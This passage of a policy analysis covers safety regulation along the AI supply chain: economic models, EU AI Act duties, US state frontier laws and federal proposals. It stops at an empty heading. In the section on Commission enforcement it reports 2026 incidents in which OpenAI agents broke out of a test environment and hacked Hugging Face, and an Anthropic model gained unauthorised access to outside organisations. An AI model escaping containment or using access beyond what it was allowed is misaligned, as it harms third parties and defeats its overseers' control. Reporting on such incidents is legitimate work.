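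This is a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves both worse off. Legal floors on both companies solve it by serving as a commitment device, which makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues point out that both companies would be willing to pay for such a rule, and suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. But companies could also want rules that burden their competitors, and a game with one developer and one specialist provides no way to distinguish the two motives.

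A private contract could do the same job as regulation if it specified how much safety work each company must do. The game allows only contracts that split revenue, and Laufer and colleagues accept that one can read their result as showing the limits of that kind of contract. The case for regulation seems to depend on companies finding it hard to verify each other's safety work. But a regulator may have just as much trouble, unless it has inspection powers that a customer lacks.

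The level of each minimum also matters. If the specialist must reach 0.40 and the developer only 0.05, the developer invests 0.05 and the product still ends up at 0.40. Once the developer's minimum passes about 0.112, it is more profitable for the developer to go back to investing 0.25. In this example, an upstream minimum less than half as high as the developer's voluntary investment is enough to undo the damage. The result that both companies' profits rise is less general than the result that regulation backfires. Laufer and colleagues did not prove it for cases where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, since the market may already reward companies enough for investing in both.

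### Which assumptions the result needs

In the game, safety is a single quantity that adds up along the chain, so a unit from the specialist fully replaces a unit from the developer. This is plausible for toxic output, which either company can reduce with more training, but much less so for a fault that only the developer can find or fix.

The result reverses, and the downstream rule makes the developer invest more, if the product is only as safe as its weaker part. Final safety is then the lower of the two companies' contributions. With the same costs and revenue, each company invests 0.25 without a rule, and final safety is 0.25. A floor of 0.40 on the specialist raises both companies' investments to 0.40, because the specialist cannot make up for a poor model and the developer must improve it or lose the sale. A floor below 0.25 changes nothing.

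The game assumes that the specialist starts from the safety level the developer reached, but Laufer and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to perform better can make it less safe, especially when its weights are open. If only half of the developer's safety work survived, the harmful range in the example would shrink to floors between about 0.28 and 0.31, because the developer would be contributing less to begin with and there would be less safety to lose. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses the same two players to study rules on openness, but there they improve the model's performance rather than its safety.

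The assumption that buyers pay for safety matters even more. If they pay only for performance, neither company invests in safety without a rule, so a rule can't make safety any lower. In the hiring example, the employer is the customer, but much of the harm falls on rejected applicants. For harms that don't affect the customer, a weak downstream rule may do little good, but it can't backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe.

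A general-purpose model also has many customers, and a rule may cover only some of them. Suppose the example instead has many identical small specialists that together bring in the same revenue. The developer then cuts its investment only if the specialists subject to the 0.40 floor account for more than 80% of that revenue. A rule for hospitals alone would therefore be unlikely to change what a large developer does. A floor closer to the unregulated level of 0.50 has more effect. If half the revenue comes from specialists that must reach 0.49, the developer halves its investment to 0.125. The regulated products end up at 0.49, while the unregulated ones fall from 0.50 to 0.375, so the customers outside the rule bear most of the damage.

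Competition between developers would weaken the result too. When the developer invests nothing, the specialist's profit falls to 0.04. If a rival developer still invested 0.25, the specialist would earn 0.1875 with it on the same revenue split, and so would switch. But the game assumes the specialist can tell which model is safer, which small companies often can't. Laufer and colleagues leave competition as an open question.

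Finally, the game assumes that the regulator can observe the product's safety and enforce the floor, although measuring safety is difficult. If the developer doubts that the regulator will enforce the floor, relying on the specialist is risky. With the 0.40 floor, the developer keeps investing 0.25 unless it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 80%. The worst outcome occurs when the developer trusts a test that the specialist can pass without investing enough to meet the floor. The developer then invests nothing, the specialist adds its usual 0.25, and the product is half as safe as it would be without a rule.

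A regulator that can't measure final safety might instead require a certain amount of work, such as a set of tests and repairs. Such a rule removes the developer's reason to cut back. If the specialist must add at least 0.40 to whatever it receives, each unit from the developer still raises final safety by a full unit, so the developer still invests 0.25 and the product reaches 0.65. The finding that regulation can backfire therefore applies to rules that set a safety level for the finished product, and much less clearly to rules that require a procedure. A required procedure helps only if it makes the product safer.

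### A later model that disputes the result

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing firms. The developer invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers. In this model, a weak minimum safety standard for the firms changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces safety investment by the developer or any of the firms.

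The main difference is in how downstream firms respond to a less safe model. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety, whereas Tsoy's firms add whatever is needed to reach a fixed final level. If that level is 100 and the developer's work is worth 40 to a firm, the firm adds 60, and if the value falls to 20, it adds 80. A legal floor of 90 makes no difference, because the firm was going to reach 100 anyway and the developer could already rely on that.

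These responses come from different assumptions about costs and benefits. Tsoy assumes that each extra unit of safety work costs a firm the same but prevents fewer accidents as the product gets safer, so the firm has a fixed target beyond which more work isn't worth the cost. Laufer and colleagues assume that every unit of safety is worth the same and that the specialist's work gets steadily more expensive. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions and to their not directly modelling competition and bargaining. The fixed target alone seems enough to explain why a weak floor has no effect, but bargaining also matters for stricter floors, because a developer that leaves more work to its customers reduces the profit they have left to share, and therefore its own fees.

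The same difference changes the effect of regulating the developer. In the example above, requiring the developer to reach 0.50 raised final safety from 0.50 to 0.75. In Tsoy's model, a moderate requirement on the developer may only replace work the firms were already doing, so the product stays at 100 until the developer alone contributes more than 100. The rule can still save money, because one developer's work serves every firm.

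Tsoy agrees that developers may invest too little without regulation. The firms using a model would collectively gain by paying for a safer one, but because they negotiate fees separately, the developer isn't fully rewarded for making it. Tsoy also warns that strict rules could drive the developer out of the market or stop firms from using its model. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and identical firms, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

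Which paper's model is closer to reality depends on whether downstream companies actually compensate for a less safe AI model, and neither paper measures this. Tsoy's assumption seems more realistic for toxic replies or bad advice about cancelling a booking, which a firm can notice and reduce with more data. It is hard to see how a firm could respond that way to a fault it cannot detect.

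## Duties of model makers, system providers and deployers in European law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on both ends of the supply chain, but they start more than two years apart. Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the Act since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes hiring tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers had split it from a larger package of digital reforms to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

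### What each company must do

In the hiring example, A trains the model, B sells the tool that scores applicants, and hospital group C uses it. The Act calls A and B "providers" because each develops something and puts it on the market under its own name. C is a deployer. B's tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended wording and most of the dates below.

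| Who | Main duties | Articles | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | Keep technical documentation, inform system providers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| A, if its model has "systemic risk" | Also evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| B, if its product talks to people or generates content | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark the content as artificial | 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by older systems) |
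| B, system provider | Manage risk, check data, keep records, allow human oversight, reach suitable accuracy, assess conformity, register the tool, monitor it after sale | 9–17, 43, 47–49, 72, 73 | 2 December 2027 |
| A and B together | Agree in writing what information and access A gives B | 25(4) | 2 December 2027 |
| C, deployer | Follow B's instructions, assign human oversight, monitor, keep logs, inform workers and applicants | 26 | 2 December 2027 |
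| C, if it provides public services | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 27 | 2 December 2027 |

Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model normally falls into the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must then deal with several risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these risks, reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), covers cyberattacks, loss of human control over models, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear incidents.

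For a less powerful model, the model maker's duties are mostly about documents, so the system provider has to make the product safe. This looks a lot like the downstream-only regulation that can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model of regulation, although many of the system provider's duties are procedures, which are less likely to backfire.

B must document how accurate the tool is for the specific groups of people it will score. It must also report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could count.

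C must give competent staff the authority to oversee the tool, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If C has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when recruiters follow the instructions, C must stop using it and tell B and the authorities. A supermarket using the tool would have these duties too. As a hospital group, C probably also has to carry out the fundamental rights assessment, which covers the groups the tool could harm and what C will do if that happens.

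None of these articles clearly requires anyone to calculate the ratio of women's to men's pass rates, which was 0.77 in the earlier example. B must look for bias in its data but does not see C's cut-off. C must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may have to compare groups only if B's instructions include that step. B could largely close this gap by adding one paragraph to its manual that calls for the comparison.

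Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. B could therefore launch the tool in November 2027 and avoid the new requirements until it significantly changed the design. The exemption may not last long, because B would have to rebuild the tool if A withdrew the old model.

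### How a company changes role

A deployer can become a provider without intending to. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online version of the amended text, has three ways for this to happen with a high-risk system:

- **Rebranding.** C puts its own name on B's tool. The companies may still divide the work differently by contract.
- **Substantial modification.** C changes the tool in a way that B did not plan for when it assessed conformity, and the change affects compliance or the tool's purpose. Moving the cut-off from 70 to 60 would not count if B had designed it to be adjustable. Adding applicants' social media posts to the scoring probably would.
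- **Change of purpose.** C takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, and uses it to rank applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can do that with a line in its terms of use. If a hospital manager then pastes CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranking, the hospital could have all of a provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

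B is already the provider of a hiring system, but because it fine-tunes A's model on CVs and job adverts, it might also become the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties like A's. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

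Suppose A used 10^26 operations, which puts B's limit at about 3.3 × 10^25. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. If A's model has 100 billion parameters and B trains it on 100 million tokens, B uses 6 × 10^19 operations. B would need more than 500,000 times as much to reach the limit.

Hardly any company that adapts a model for use in hiring will count as a model provider. This spares thousands of small firms from writing model documentation, but the threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor measure of danger. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a short training run and stay far below the threshold.

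### Missing and doubled duties for an agent

Legal roles are harder to assign for the recruiting agent from the earlier example. If B sells it for recruitment, B is the provider of a high-risk system and C is the deployer. If B sells it as a general office assistant and C tells it to fill a nursing post, C has probably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider.

Many products will fall between these cases. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional material, so the phrase "help with admin and HR" in a brochure could matter as much as the contract. If B and C each think the other is the provider, neither will assess the agent. If both are cautious, they may duplicate the assessment, and B will do it without knowing what C has connected the agent to.

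Other duties may be missing altogether. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers agents that use search engines and other web services while they work. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier of any service that a high-risk system uses. But the agent may connect to a service only for a moment, and the service's operator may not know that it is part of a hiring system. Schnurr also points out that a provider using a model through an API usually cannot see the supplier's logs, even though the provider may need them to work out why the agent rejected an applicant.

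Annex III covers the agent's job adverts and its filtering of applicants, but not its spending, so the rules for high-risk systems offer C little help if the agent wastes 30,000 euros on adverts. Whoever is the provider must already ensure that applicants are told they are dealing with an AI.

### Who checks the hiring tool

B checks its own tool through "internal control", the procedure Article 43(2) sets for providers of hiring systems. B compares its documentation, quality management and design process with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale, though national authorities can investigate it later.

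The alternative to self-assessment is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only uses listed in Annex III that may need this. Their providers can still choose self-assessment if they fully apply harmonised standards. For AI in products such as medical devices, existing product law determines who does the assessment.

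A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that spells out a broad legal requirement in more specific terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard could describe how to measure it and what to record. If B follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, then under Article 40, B is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees must then show why. B may ignore the standard, but must then make its own case that the tool complies.

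These standards are late, which was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus delay. If they do not arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect under Article 41. Without a standard, the provider of a biometric system must get an outside assessment unless it can apply common specifications. B only has to decide for itself what accuracy is "appropriate" and certify that its tool achieves it, which is a weak check on a product that can reject thousands of people. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools under Article 43(6), but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

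### External evaluators in the code of practice

For general-purpose models, the closest thing to an outside check before release is in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025. The code describes one way to comply with Articles 53 and 55. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that most leading Western labs signed it, but Meta did not. Companies that did not sign must show compliance by other means.

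Signatories whose models have systemic risk agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test them, in addition to their own tests. The code has two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, for instance one that has already been through the code's full process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

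After release, signatories also give some external evaluators free access to the model for further study, again unless it is similarly safe or safer.

The exception for safer models is reasonable in principle, since a developer may release many minor variants in a year. But the developer makes the comparison itself, partly with quick benchmarks, which could miss a new danger that an outsider would have looked for. The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse, because a developer that offers little time or poor access may find that no good evaluator wants the job.

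### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

The Commission had little power to enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

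The Commission can also test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The detailed rules, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), are quite strong on paper. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including any access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints an expert, it must take into account any contract the expert had with a developer in the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

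Using these powers takes skilled people. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the model rules, has 140 staff members, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Bertuzzi notes that the Commission competes with private companies for such staff and plans to draw on a scientific panel and specialist safety firms.

The first cases concern incidents from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.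 On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. (Article 2(6) has another exemption, for models made solely for scientific research, but that hardly fits a commercial developer.)

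Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would presumably be that Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks of any systemic-risk model they sell, and that the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The breach would then be the poor assessment of a model on the market, with the escape as evidence. This seems plausible, but it depends on whether the models were on sale in the EU then or later. OpenAI could also object that it disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

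The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which is another possible ground for applying the Act. The agents' accidental escape fits this category poorly, even though they reached real computers, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* finds a similarly unclear line in medicine, where the Act may cover a trial of a tool's clinical purpose but not purely technical checks.

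### Who pays for harm

The AI Act has no rules on compensation, but the revised Product Liability Directive does. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that go on sale after that date. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it now explicitly covers software, including AI. B would be liable as the manufacturer of the tool, and A could be liable as the maker of a defective component. A victim can claim the full amount from either. C is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the product.

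The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It will presume a product is defective if the company refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act may therefore help a victim win compensation.

But a rejected job applicant will usually get no compensation under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or lost income on their own. If B's software sorted emergency patients instead of applicants, a patient who came to harm could sue B.

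The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An applicant must now rely on national equality law. EU rules shift the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but most of those facts are in B's and C's records.

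### Small providers between secrecy and duty

B may have only twenty employees, but it must explain how A's model affects the risks, data quality and accuracy of its own tool. A can cite trade secrets and has far more bargaining power. Schnurr warns that making the high-risk provider alone collect information from every supplier can place "an excessive burden" on it. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper or gave input, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

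B does have some rights. Article 53 already requires A to tell system providers about the model's capabilities and limits, and B can complain to the Commission if A breaks the rules. From December 2027, Article 25(4) will also require a written agreement between A and B. The Omnibus added AI models by name to the inputs that Article 25(4) covers, but it did not give B the specific list of documents, failure modes and test access that a new provider gets under Article 25(2). B can ask only for what is "necessary", and the two companies have to agree on what that means.

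Schnurr's main remedy is to pass information along the chain of existing contracts. If B buys A's model through a cloud company, B would ask the cloud company, which would ask A. This is more practical than expecting B to find and contract with every supplier, some of which it cannot identify. But one unhelpful company can block the information, and Schnurr admits that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what suppliers further up the chain owe each other.

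He would also make the method of sharing depend on how sensitive the information is. A would publish general facts about its model, share test results with B in confidence, and show its most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. A would have to announce updates and new risks without waiting for B to ask. The AI Office would provide model contracts and guidance on what information is needed to meet each legal requirement, and contracts would settle in advance what happens if a supplier cannot or will not deliver. These measures would save a small company a lot of legal work. Verification by a third party is less useful when something goes wrong, because B cannot repair a fault in how the tool scores career breaks if it knows only that someone else has examined the model.

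Schnurr's most debatable proposal would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses of their products, an opt-out that Article 25(4) does not currently contain. A supplier could not rely on the disclaimer if it had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted that use. This is fair to the supplier of a web service who does not know it is being used to screen nurses. But it would also give the developer of a leading model an easy way to avoid the duty, and if the few developers with suitable models all used it, B would have nobody to buy from. Schnurr expects market incentives to prevent this, because developers that support compliance will attract customers. Those incentives are more likely to help large customers than a company of twenty people.

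## Duties of companies and government in American law and proposals

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and the White House has a voluntary scheme for examining new models before release. In the hiring example, these measures apply only to company A, and only if its model is large enough. B and C are mainly subject to discrimination and consumer protection law, most of it written before anyone sold such tools.

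### A safety plan the developer writes itself

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The law does not specify which tests to run or what level of risk is acceptable.

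*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents this design as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Rules written too early may entrench the wrong precautions, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. California therefore trusts developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check their claims. Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

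Suppose A's framework promises not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests in testing. By the day of release, A must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If A releases the model when the safeguards block only 97%, it breaks its own framework and the state can seek a penalty. The same release would have been lawful if A had promised 90%.

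The law therefore gives A a reason to promise little. Publication partly offsets this, since critics can compare A's 90% with a competitor's 99%. A must also publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it has 30 days to publish a change, so the text seems to allow A to lower its figure to 95% the day before release and explain why three weeks later.

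Checking compliance is the weaker half of SB 53's design. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Illinois has gone further by requiring a yearly outside audit from 2028. Singer and colleagues support California's approach but accept that the state needs more capacity to carry out evaluations.

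### Thresholds and penalties in three states

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" developer as one that trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but only large ones need a framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws and is the main source for the differences below.

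| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Receives developers' reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
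| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |

New York's office can write new rules, including reporting requirements, which could make the law stricter without another vote. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, large, privately held developers must also tell the office who owns at least 5% of the company.

SB 53's computing threshold includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But B does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning A's model, because the threshold applies to the computing that a company has itself used or intends to use. The result is the same under the EU's one-third rule, but it takes more calculation.

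The revenue threshold is easier to criticise. A start-up with 2 billion dollars from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as A's without needing a safety framework. It would only have to publish the basic facts and report serious incidents. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would cover such a company, because it also applies to developers that spend more than 1 billion dollars on AI research and development.

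Any fixed threshold will also go out of date. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models. One that is too narrow misses dangerous models, and more efficient training could produce dangerous abilities with fewer than 10^26 operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

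The penalties are small for companies of this size, and a large developer probably has more to fear from the publicity than from the fine. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer right at the threshold, and less than half an hour's sales for one with revenue of 20 billion dollars. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be 600 million dollars for the larger company. New York's law originally allowed 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

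### What the state laws leave out

The framework needs to cover only "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

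A hiring tool that passes 29% of women and 38% of men does none of these. A would have no duty under SB 53 to look for that gap, even if the fault were in its model and affected millions of applicants. B and C would have no duties under the law at all, because neither trained a frontier model. The same is true of a hospital that gives an AI agent access to patients' records, or a bank that lets an agent move money.

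This focus on developers was new. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, contrasts SB 53 with earlier bills aimed at businesses that use AI tools. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is just as important, and that developers cannot be expected to do it alone. The example of the 400 deployers supports Howell on local faults, which developers can't see. But it isn't an argument against SB 53, because hospitals and employers can hardly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

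The state laws also give no official the power to stop a release. SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Critics had called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the strictest bills failed and the ones that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. Legislators may have learned from industry practice or given up what they could not pass. Either way, these laws do more to keep companies from abandoning existing precautions than to make them take new ones.

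### Colorado and the Workday case

At the other end of the supply chain, Colorado's 2024 law, SB 205, required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. C would have had to run a risk management programme, tell applicants about the tool and assess its impact. B, as the tool's developer, would have had a similar duty of care. MultiState reports that legislators delayed the law before it took effect and that similar bills elsewhere made little progress in 2025. Under the law Colorado passed in 2026, both companies can be liable according to their relative fault, but a court has to work out each one's share.

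*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the same two companies under much older law. If the claim that a vendor acts as the employer's agent succeeds, vendors across the country will have a reason to test for differences in results between groups, even though no legislature has required it. SB 53 could not have this effect because it does not cover a vendor in Workday's position, however high its revenue, unless the vendor has trained a frontier model.

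The 2024 ruling that let the claim proceed does not settle what B should have done. The statutes forbid discrimination but don't list any tests, so a careful vendor can't know in advance whether it has done enough. Colorado's original law offered more certainty because it named the documents a company had to produce, but it required this paperwork from every company, whether or not its tool discriminated.

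### Early access for the federal government

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release. The administration had completed a framework for this by August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, describes a preview window of up to 30 days. The tests of cyber capabilities and the thresholds that determine which models are covered are classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House has not published it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed its completion gave no details of its contents.

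Publishing a test of hacking ability could show attackers which methods work and let developers train their models to do well on it. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't explain why the rules of the scheme are secret too. Outsiders cannot tell which models are covered or what happens if a model does badly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so the companies with the most to gain or lose know more about the scheme than their smaller competitors or the public.

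Secrecy also makes it harder for states to rely on federal standards. California can accept a federal law or guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules, and Illinois has a similar but broader provision. But state officials must first find that the federal standards are substantially equivalent to theirs or stricter, which is difficult if they can't cite the document.

The scheme is voluntary, so a company can decline to take part, or release its model on day 31 whatever the government found. Officials could still use a bad result to persuade a company to wait, and most companies would probably hesitate to release a model that the government had privately called dangerous. Officials would have the least influence over a company that never submitted its model.

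### Who may stop a release

The proposals for a federal law overlap a good deal on frameworks, testing and incident reports, but differ most on whether anyone besides the developer could keep a model off the market.

| Arrangement | Before release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Developer publishes its framework and a report on the model | Developer |
| White House framework | Developer may give the government up to 30 days' access | Developer |
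| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer publishes its framework and a safety report | Developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Mandatory evaluation | Developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer tests the model, and an independent evaluator publishes a review | Developer or government |
| Amodei's November plan | Mandatory risk assessment and outside testing | Developer or government, which could also block training |

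OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, one day after the executive order. The blueprint would make evaluation mandatory but would not let the government forbid a release. It would build on what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns existing state rules into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

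Government evaluations of AI models could change what companies do even if the government cannot block a release. If the government tells a developer that its model can attack power grids and the developer releases it anyway, plaintiffs in any later lawsuit will use the warning as key evidence. But a company that is about to run out of money, or that believes a competitor will release something similar next week, may accept that risk.

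Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government power to "block or deter" model releases, which Anthropic says goes beyond current law and existing proposals in Congress. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. In an essay of the same title, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this with how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He would have a government agency or government-authorised private organisations test the models, and officials could reverse a release as well as prevent one.

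A power to block makes releasing the model illegal, and a court can presumably order the company to withdraw it. A power to deter leaves the choice with the company but fines it for choosing wrongly, which works only if the expected fine is larger than the gain. If an early release would earn a developer an extra $300 million, a $1 million fine would not matter. A fine of 3% of $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, which is enough only if the developer thinks it has at least an even chance of paying. Anthropic wants fines that depend on global revenue and rise with each violation, so its proposal could deter far more than the state laws do. But a fine comes after the violation, which is too late for a model that might kill thousands of people.

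In a plan published in November 2026, Amodei goes further and proposes that the government be able to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power to block only releases would miss these cases, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. However, blocking training is harder to justify with evidence, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

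The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is closer to the state laws. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, large developers would publish frameworks and safety reports, and would report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft provides for independent verification organisations and protects whistleblowers.

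Representative Sam Liccardo's bill uses a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. A company that skips the conditions loses this protection in court, but the safe harbour by itself does not allow anyone to stop a release. If companies are unlikely to be sued successfully without the safe harbour, few will bother to qualify for it. The conditions also have to be demanding, or a company could protect itself from large claims by running some cheap tests.

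### Blocking a model on imperfect evidence

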